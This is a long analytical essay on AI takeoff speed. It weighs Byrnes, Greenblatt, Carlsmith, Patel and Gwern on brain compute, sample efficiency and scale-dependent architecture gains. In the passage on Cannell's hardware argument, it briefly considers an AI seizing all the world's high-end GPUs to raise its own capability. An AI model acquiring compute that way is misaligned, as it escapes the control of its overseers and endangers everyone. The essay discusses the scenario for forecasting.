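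Another commenter argued that because evolution searches by small steps, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, perhaps 20, that each helped when it appeared. Developers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. A third person objected that people copying a finished machine may add its parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but an incomplete copy of a modern one might not run at all.

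Byrnes does not dispute that a brain-like system would work badly before it worked well, but he expects nearly all of that early stage to come before the period he estimates at zero to 30 person-years.

In Greenblatt's view, efficiency is the slow ingredient that Byrnes had asked for. The first system to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime, and might already beat people at some specific tasks. Closing that gap would then take researchers 6.3 years if efficiency tripled each year, as it has for language models, or three years if it rose tenfold each year. Meanwhile, a lab could improve the system by using more chips. Greenblatt conceded that this would be fairly quick if the big data centers built for language models were still available, and much slower once the lab had to wait for new chips.

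He also expects somebody to use a very large cluster to train a less efficient system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

If he is right, the existing stock of chips could make the algorithm's arrival more gradual. The more compute a lab has, the less efficient an algorithm can be when it first becomes useful. Byrnes's thousandfold saving puts human-level training at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A frontier-scale training run in late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 250,000 times as much. A version of the algorithm that was 250,000 times less efficient could reach human level in such a run, if more compute made up for its faults. With efficiency tripling each year, researchers would then need another 11 years to reach Byrnes's figure, or fewer if their AI systems helped.

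A sudden jump could still happen, but only if nobody tries the inefficient version at full scale or if that version fails however much compute it gets. The first is quite plausible, because a lab would have to spend a very large sum on a method that still looked worse than the transformer in small tests.

Greenblatt thinks developers could combine imitation with trial-and-error learning in practically any paradigm. They could modify a brain-like algorithm to spend 10^26 FLOP learning from the best human data, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes imagined giving a clever person a module that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation, and expected it to hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that language models learn more from text than what to repeat. For example, training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better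 at many other tasks. The success of language models supports his view, but nobody can test the combination until the new algorithm exists.

### How likely Greenblatt thinks a jump is

Greenblatt expects takeoff to last about six months to a few years, depending on where the start and end are set, with some chance of about a decade. He gives roughly a 3% chance that a small team with less compute than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. This estimate assumes that no larger group has already built powerful AI and that other groups are not deliberately holding back. He does not consider the figure very stable and might give a slightly higher one in a forecast, out of deference to people who think such a jump is more likely.

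Greenblatt takes a jump by a larger developer more seriously. He gives a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or about 400 times as much effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He gives a 20% chance of such an advance before vastly superhuman AI. These figures cover any large paradigm shift or burst of algorithmic progress, whether or not it involves a new architecture. He thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the possibility, and that the greater supply of compute made it more plausible.

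A takeoff could also be fast without a single big discovery. Greenblatt estimated that ten times more effective compute improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. If that gain rose to four to six standard deviations near human level, AI could pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. He considered this plausible but unlikely.

The two sides disagree about whether the rise of language models is evidence for gradual arrival. Greenblatt thinks the massive investment in AI favors the gradual view by about two to one, because that view predicted the investment and the rival view made no particular prediction. Christiano made a similar calculation in 2023 using AI revenue. Suppose someone who expects fast takeoff thinks annual AI revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely.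 Revenue of $1 billion rules out a third of that range and favors the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, which the industry has since reached, the factor is three.

Byrnes objected that he had never made such a prediction. He said his view concerns AGI and has nothing to do with income from language models. He is right that the range was Christiano's own. But Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive in a world not wildly different from today's, and that becomes harder to believe as language models change more of the economy.

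### How new a new paradigm would be

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor in the transformer. They share older ancestors, such as modern deep learning (which he dates to 2010) and the multilayer perceptron of 1967, with a much wider family of methods. He then asked which ancestor AGI would share with them. He argued that AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the brain is one, and that it will probably use deep learning. Even prominent critics of language models do not expect the common ancestor to be much older. In his account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from within deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

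An architecture similar to the transformer could use much of the same software and engineering, so a lab could scale it up sooner than one built on unfamiliar principles. But that similarity would also make a thousandfold gain less likely.

Alexander expects the next paradigm to begin where language models stop and to progress at the same rate. While scaling works, leading labs have no need to risk a new method. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then continue scaling with whichever one succeeded. He says past paradigms also took over when their predecessors could no longer use more scale efficiently.

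The new method would not necessarily start at the same level as the old one. If labs ignored alternatives until progress stalled, one alternative might by then have become much more efficient without anyone running it at full scale. Alexander writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the labs have now done. A lab willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could therefore quickly give it enough compute to train models as large as a human brain. This is the hardware overhang, although his essay otherwise predicts a smooth continuation.

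### Whether software keeps up with hardware

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and GPU programming, doubts that today's chips have much unused potential. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he used the history of video games as evidence. Every few years, new hardware offered several times the speed and memory, and programmers soon learned to use nearly all of it. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine like Unreal Engine 5 to run on a GeForce 2, a graphics card from 2000.

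Cannell described the limit as a Pareto frontier, where improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another. New chips move the frontier outward, and software approaches it within years rather than decades. An algorithm that was suddenly many orders of magnitude better on current chips would have to come from a rare, isolated region of possible designs that researchers had missed. It would also have to run well on hardware that manufacturers increasingly design for the current paradigm.

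The record of language models only partly fits this. The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold. By Byrnes's rough breakdown, better algorithms, data and optimization account for a factor of 100, so the hardware of 2019 could in principle have trained an equivalent model for a hundredth of what OpenAI spent. Researchers took up to seven years to learn how, a long lag compared with the one in Cannell's video game example. But they learned through many separate improvements, as the gradual view would predict.

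Cannell's argument about hardware has held up less well. He estimated that human-level training takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that all the high-end GPUs of 2023, fewer than a million, could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. He assumed that each level of ability above human needs ten times more compute. At the higher estimate, an AI that seized all those chips would need about ten days to gain one level. With about 40 times as much hardware, the same calculation gives one level in six hours and a second within three days. Nobody could use all the world's chips as one efficient machine, so the real times would be much longer. But scarce hardware is a weaker argument against a fast takeoff than it was when he wrote, and more of his case now depends on the claim about software.

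### Where the two sides part

The people who expect a jump and those who expect a gradual arrival give different answers to these factual questions:

- How much compute does human-level learning need? Byrnes's guess is around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Cannell's is 50 to 5,000 times higher.
- Do the gains from a better architecture grow with scale, so that small tests understate them?
- Will a method that works in a small test also work in a frontier-scale run, or will researchers first need years to find its scaling recipe, the settings that make it train well at that size?
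- How soon would a leading lab run a promising but inferior method on a very large cluster?
- Did AlphaGo and similar systems really jump ahead of earlier progress, or did they follow from a sharp rise in effort?
- Can a new kind of learner make early use of human data, and what else would it need that existing data centers cannot supply?
- Could AI systems do the remaining research fast enough to turn years of improvement into months?
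- Would people outside the project see a weak version before the strong one existed?

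## Does the human brain show that far more efficient algorithms exist?

Byrnes's low figure for training compute is based on the brain, which learns to do intellectual work without a data center. People may call the brain more efficient than AI systems because it uses less energy, does less computation, or learns from less data. Only the comparisons of computation and data are evidence about algorithms.

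The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 draws up to 700. Most of this difference comes from the hardware. Cutting the energy per operation tenfold would make every AI system cheaper to run, but it wouldn't improve the algorithms. A brain-like program also wouldn't need to match the brain's power use to be worth running. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $20 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

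### How much computation the brain does

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and summarized his findings in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate and by the arithmetic needed to model the effect of one spike at one synapse:

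(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The same range allows up to a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons to determine whether it fires, which is more than he expected many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He was less certain about learning, but thought it would probably fit within the range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow compared with spikes. He expected the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

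Carlsmith checked this range against three other methods. One starts from image recognition, a brain function that computers can already imitate. A small image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better the cortex is at it. His high-end guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Estimates based on models of the retina ranged from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

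The next method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict limit for the brain, which need not work by ordinary FLOP. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One version gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, while a looser one by Paul Christiano suggested 10^14 or less.

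Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. His central figure equals the peak sixteen-bit rate of one H100. He estimated how much would suffice, and a better design might need less. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not the minimum needed.

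In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes started from Carlsmith's report and reached a lower estimate. He preferred the low end for the number of synapses and the arithmetic at each one. He also argued that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to simulate neurons. His example was the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. Imitating its circuits almost perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, but cruder software ran the games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes allowed for a saving of perhaps a factor of 100 from this, and said he was giving no justification for the number. He treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, and so concluded that a single gaming card could be enough.

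When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI at human parity five years after the first such AI. That is 3,000 times his figure. He noted that their test of human parity was easier than his.

The brain's memory is just as hard to estimate. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of incompressible information, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. In 2024, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card he had in mind, but he kept his overall estimate.

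### A lifetime of learning and a training run

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by 10^9 gives a rough total for learning from birth to skilled adulthood. The table compares this total with the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 and the nearly 10^27 used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Astra figure comes from The New York Times, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101*. It is about twice the estimate for Grok 4 but well below the 5 × 10^27 that Epoch AI's trend would suggest.

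| Brain compute, FLOP/s | Total over 10^9 seconds | GPT-4, in lifetimes | GPT-6 Astra, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's main range) | 10^22 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 10^23 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 10^26 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more) | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

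On the central estimate of the brain's computation, a thousand H100s at 40% utilization could do a lifetime's computation in about a month, for roughly $2 million. OpenAI would have spent a thousand lifetimes' worth of compute on GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has shown that it is an AGI in Byrnes's sense. This is evidence that better algorithms are possible, but its strength depends heavily on which estimate is right. At the top of the main range, GPT-4 used less compute than a person does in a lifetime, and GPT-6 Astra used only ten lifetimes' worth.

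The central row also implies a smaller efficiency gain than Byrnes expects. He expects human-level training to take a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, while Carlsmith's central figure implies a twentieth. The same brain looks a thousand times more efficient when compared with GPT-6 Astra, but only because OpenAI used more compute to train that model.

A language model also learns much more than one person, including dozens of languages and the basics of most professions, so part of the extra compute goes toward breadth. The compute one brain uses in a lifetime also understates what it takes to produce a top expert. Tens of thousands of children in East Asia have attended full-time Go schools, and very few became champions, whereas one training run of DeepMind's MuZero program reliably produces a champion-level player. Counting every student's brain would multiply the human total by tens of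 thousands. This adjustment matters less for ordinary abilities, which almost everyone acquires, and a developer who had trained one exceptional AI could copy it.

Brains and language models also differ in how much computation learning takes compared with working. Byrnes estimates that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate, based on language models, that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people think the brain is so large that training it properly would take millions of years, longer than any animal could live. Byrnes suspects this is part of the explanation but doubts it is most of it.

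### Two hundred million words

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, calculated that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

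Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on this in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. To teach a model one office skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one.

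Language models earn money despite this waste because a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Companies have therefore had less reason to look for a more sample-efficient method than the size of the gap might suggest.

### Evolution, the senses and earlier experience

The genome is too small for evolution to have passed on much learned knowledge, which counts against the common objection that evolution gave newborns hundreds of millions of years of pre-training. Its 3 billion or so letters fit in 750 megabytes at two bits each and have to specify the whole body, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution found something like good settings and training goals for the brain, and that each person learns the equivalent of the parameters after birth. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the goals matter most, meaning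 innate rewards for things like food, company and new experiences.

The small size of the genome supports Byrnes's argument in one respect. If people inherit a learning procedure rather than a store of knowledge, someone could in principle write that procedure as a fairly short program. But a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution produced this one through trial and error across an enormous number of animals. Researchers have rediscovered some pieces of it, such as rewards for novelty. Agent57, a DeepMind system that uses such rewards, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari test, including some where earlier systems hardly scored.

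Another objection is that children learn from much more than words. In 2024, Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. His figure for the optic nerve's data rate was probably about eight times too high. With a lower rate and some allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits of visual data, which is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of training text.

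At four bits per token, the child's visual input would be 600 trillion tokens. Patel puts all sensory data up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands or more, probably because what a person sees changes little from one second to the next. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and adds that fairly small models can already learn what is in images and sound.

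Blind and deaf people provide better evidence than any count of bits. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If the quantity mattered much, people born blind would be far less intelligent than others, and they are not. He says the same of deafblind people. Patel notes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This evidence answers the objection about quantity well, but it does not show that a person could learn from text alone, because deafblind people still handle objects, move around and learn by touch what their actions do.

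The third objection is that learning to drive is fine-tuning. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, but only after 16 years of learning how objects and people move. Patel replies that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting those years. This looks about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven some 10 billion miles with the company's software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or roughly 3,500 times the 93,000 or so waking hours in 16 years. The ratio is only about 70 for the roughly 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven themselves, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

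The limited memory of car computers complicates the comparison. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has some 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times larger than any network that fits in that memory, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same skill.

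Experiments support the idea that earlier experience greatly helps people learn new tasks. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then changed the graphics so that ladders, enemies and keys were unrecognizable. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and they explored almost at random. A learning program slowed down much less because it had never relied on those cues. People learned the original game quickly largely because they already knew what ladders and keys were for.

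### What an unlimited number of parameters would save

If the brain needs little data because it is so large, companies could close the gap by building larger networks of the present kind. Patel tested this with the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the floor. The second term is the error from the network's limited size (N parameters), and the third is the error from limited data (D tokens). The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

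When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between size and data, the size term equals β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. Because the data term shrinks so slowly as D grows, the developer could then reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A corrected fit from 2024 gives a factor of about 7.

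Companies often train small models on more text than this optimum, which leaves more to gain from making the models larger. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original constants put that gain at a factor of about 55. This is still far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

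His arithmetic is right, but it applies to only one way of training. DeepMind fitted the law to networks of up to about 16 billion parameters, each trained on plenty of text. Nobody has measured what happens when a network of 100 trillion parameters is trained many times on the text of a small library.

### Whether the gap mostly dissolves

A LessWrong post the same month argued that most of the sample efficiency gap comes from unfair comparisons and that known methods can close much of the rest. The post agreed that people use less data but denied that this points to an undiscovered algorithm that takes little compute to train.

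On this view, the main missing piece is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and then practices in a simulation made from those predictions. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15. It failed badly at games that require patient exploration, scoring 100 in Private Eye, where people score about 70,000.

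Language model developers could also get more from the text they have. Training a model four times on the same text is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added the new documents to the training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

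Most of these methods spend extra computation on each real example. The author therefore expected sample-efficient AI to need more compute than current models, and thought it unlikely that anyone could train an AGI with less than a thousand times the compute of the best consumer GPU. If so, the brain's sample efficiency is no reason to expect a sudden capability jump on existing chips.

The brain is a problem for this argument because, on Carlsmith's central estimate, it needs little data and little compute. For a lifetime to take as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training, the brain would have to do about 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of his main range. If it does less, the author has to assume that the little we inherit from evolution saves a great deal of computation, which would itself be a much more efficient algorithm. The post also gave the brain's size as a major reason for its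 sample efficiency. A commenter replied with Patel's calculation, which limits how much size alone can explain.

Byrnes replied in the comments that he had inferred the low compute requirement mainly from what he thinks the brain computes, and only secondarily from how little data it needs. He accepted that a beginner's 30 hours of driving are not comparable with Waymo's data. But he argued that no existing learning algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he said, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

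The author disagreed, giving about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, which he thinks is one reason nobody has done it. His claim is testable, but until somebody trains such a system, Byrnes has the stronger argument on this point.

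Byrnes also thought that imagined practice should count when comparing how efficiently AI systems and humans learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. A person who replays a chess game in his head has to stop paying attention to the world, so imagined practice takes up part of a human lifetime. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a system like Dreamer as already close to human efficiency.

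He conceded that one can think of the brain, without contradiction, as a huge language model with 100 trillion parameters. He does not believe that it is one, because people keep learning throughout life, do not learn by imitation the way language models do, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern agrees that the gap is large but doubts that a better architecture explains it. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly use, but none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter. The human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, without an obvious new mechanism. Different kinds of artificial networks also have similar scaling exponents, which would be odd if finding the right design were enough to close the gap.

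He suggests that today's networks are too small for what they learn and receive too much data. They memorize facts and shortcuts, which lowers their error quickly but keeps them from finding simpler rules that would work more widely. Small networks trained on arithmetic can move past memorization, in a process researchers call "grokking". The network first memorizes the examples and fails on new ones, but if training continues long enough, with pressure to keep the parameters small, it sometimes finds the actual rule and answers new problems correctly.

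Gwern proposes producing the same change in a language model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. The developer would repeatedly raise and lower the training step size. Large steps would push the network out of a memorized solution, and small ones would let it settle into a better one. He calls the plan speculative and suggests first trying it on hard arithmetic problems with small models, to see whether the scaling exponent improves.

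Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on about 130 million tokens would take less than half of GPT-4's training compute, even with a hundred passes through the data. By the usual 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, each pass takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fitting the model in memory would be harder, because the parameters alone, at two bytes each, would fill about 2,500 H100s.

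If Gwern is right, a large gain could come from a new way of scaling up a fairly ordinary network. The gain might look sudden, because he expects the model to perform poorly until late in training. But he thinks very large GPU clusters would become much less useful, because the many training steps have to run one after another. A lab could probably train such a model on chips it already has, but might gain little by using ten times as many. All this depends on whether grokking works for language at a huge scale, and the evidence so far comes from very small problems.

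### What an existence proof leaves open

The brain doesn't show when people will find a better algorithm. Birds showed that heavy things can fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before the Wright brothers took off. Some people who accept the sample efficiency gap conclude that AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close it. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that the change will be abrupt once somebody does. Carlsmith warned that creating the right software might be extremely hard even with fast enough computers. However, the falling price of experiments gives some reason to expect the discovery sooner than the long record of failure would suggest. At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, a lifetime's computation now costs about $200,000. Many research groups can afford that, while almost none could afford the same computation a decade ago.

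It is also uncertain how well the brain's algorithm would run on GPUs, because GPUs separate memory from calculation, while synapses do both. Carlsmith counted arithmetic operations and assumed that memory and data transfer would be adequate.

The first version might also be less efficient than a brain. Byrnes estimated in 2023 that one gaming card would be enough to run an AGI, but that was for three years after people had widely learned how to build one. He thought that if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with scale, much as Greenblatt expects.

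## How the gains from past architectures grew with scale

The best-documented change of architecture in language modeling is the switch from LSTMs to transformers after 2017. Several groups have estimated how much compute the switch saved, and their results suggest that the saving was modest in small models and grew with model size. If a future architecture behaved the same way, a small test would lead researchers to underestimate what it could do on existing chips.

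### Where the 22,000-fold estimate came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, supplied the best-known estimate that language models need about a third as much compute each year. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. They then fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and the same amount of data are worth more each year:

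L = A / (N × e^(nY))^α + B / (D × e^(dY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the year. The yearly rates of progress are n and d. In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a trend of this kind from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

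Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened the range for the halving time to between 2 and 22 months. At 22 months, nine years of progress would yield only about a 30-fold gain.

The preferred formula also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. Ho and colleagues tried variants in which the scaling exponents could differ, and these predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost as well, so the published results were too noisy to show whether gains grew with scale. For the transformer alone, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 46).

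### Rebuilding the gains in small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Newer ways of representing word order saved about 30% of the compute, and a newer activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside the network) saved about 15%. Moving the step that rescales numbers inside the network helped more, but most single changes gave less than a twofold gain.

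The changes also improved efficiency less in combination than their separate gains implied. The separate gains of four improvements made after 2017 multiply to 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T. The measured gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer was a factor of 7.9, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7.

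Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which send each token to only a few of many specialized sub-networks), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

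The researchers trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same kind of web text and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each architecture. They also trained "retro" transformers without the later improvements.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target error fell. To reach an error of 3.4 above the floor, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times less. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017's notable models gave a gain of about 77-fold. Old and new transformers improved at almost the same rate, with scaling exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM.

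Extending the curves further, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues took that amount of compute as typical of notable models in 2023. The switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The total is within a factor of seven of Ho's estimate, but almost all of it depends on training at large scale.

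### Why the gain grows

Suppose the old architecture's error above the floor is A × C^(−a) and the new one's is B × C^(−b), where b is larger than a. Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain when the old architecture uses compute C. The new architecture then reaches the same error with C / f(C):

A × C^(−a) = B × (C / f(C))^(−b)

Solving for f(C) gives:

f(C) = (A / B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute for as long as both curves hold. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.0625, the power is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and a 10^8-fold increase multiplies it by about 40.

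The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the gain grows as LSTM compute to the power of 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. Their two comparisons agree with this. Reducing an LSTM's error from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times as much compute, and the gain rose 3.7-fold over that range, close to the expected 3.6-fold (1.9 squared).

### From a three-day test to a frontier-scale run

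The table continues the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.0625. It assumes the new architecture has a gain of 2 at 10^20 FLOP.

| Compute | Hardware needed, at 40% utilization | Compute-equivalent gain | New architecture's error above the floor, at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | One H100 for 40 minutes | 0.8 | 1% higher |
| 10^20 FLOP | One H100 for three days | 2 | 4% lower |
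| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Ten H100s for two weeks | 4.4 | 9% lower |
| 10^24 FLOP | A thousand H100s for a month | 13 | 15% lower |
| 10^28 FLOP | A million H100s for nine and a half months | 80 | 24% lower |

A researcher who stopped after 40 minutes would conclude that the new architecture was slightly worse. After three days, its error would be 4% lower, a gap small enough that better settings for the old architecture might close it. At 10^28 FLOP, about twice the estimated size of the largest runs of late 2026, the old architecture would need 80 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error.

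A lab that used the full 10^28 FLOP on the new architecture would gain even more, since matching its model with the old architecture would take about 240 times as much compute. The gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute used on the new architecture. In this example, the gain grows by a factor of 1.8 for each tenfold increase in C.

A hardware overhang is more worrying if an architecture's advantage grows with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM took years to reach a factor of hundreds, because companies first had to buy the chips for larger runs. A new architecture with a similar advantage in its scaling exponent could make the same gain in a single run on existing chips, if researchers could get it to train well at that size.

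The same arithmetic gives a gain of only 4.4 for ten H100s running for two weeks, the amount of compute Byrnes expects researchers to use. The transformer is therefore a better precedent for a jump at a large lab than for one in a small group. Byrnes could answer that a brain-like algorithm would have a much lower curve from the start, but the transformer is not evidence for that.

More compute also makes a better architecture easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. In that world, somebody who tried a badly built transformer would still see a huge advantage over the LSTM, perhaps a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. In the table, a lab whose routine experiments use 10^24 FLOP would find a 13-fold gain that a researcher with one chip could easily miss. Larger experiments should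 therefore reveal such an architecture earlier, but a lab running them could also use a large gain as soon as it found one.

Researchers can see that a gain is growing by comparing runs at several small sizes, without waiting for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. It is much harder to predict where the growth will end. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to about 36,000.

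### Whether the transformer looked good from the start

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It divided improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the team's tests on a reduced GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5x. Some improvements classed as compute-dependent made small models perform worse than the baseline, but the gap closed as the models grew.

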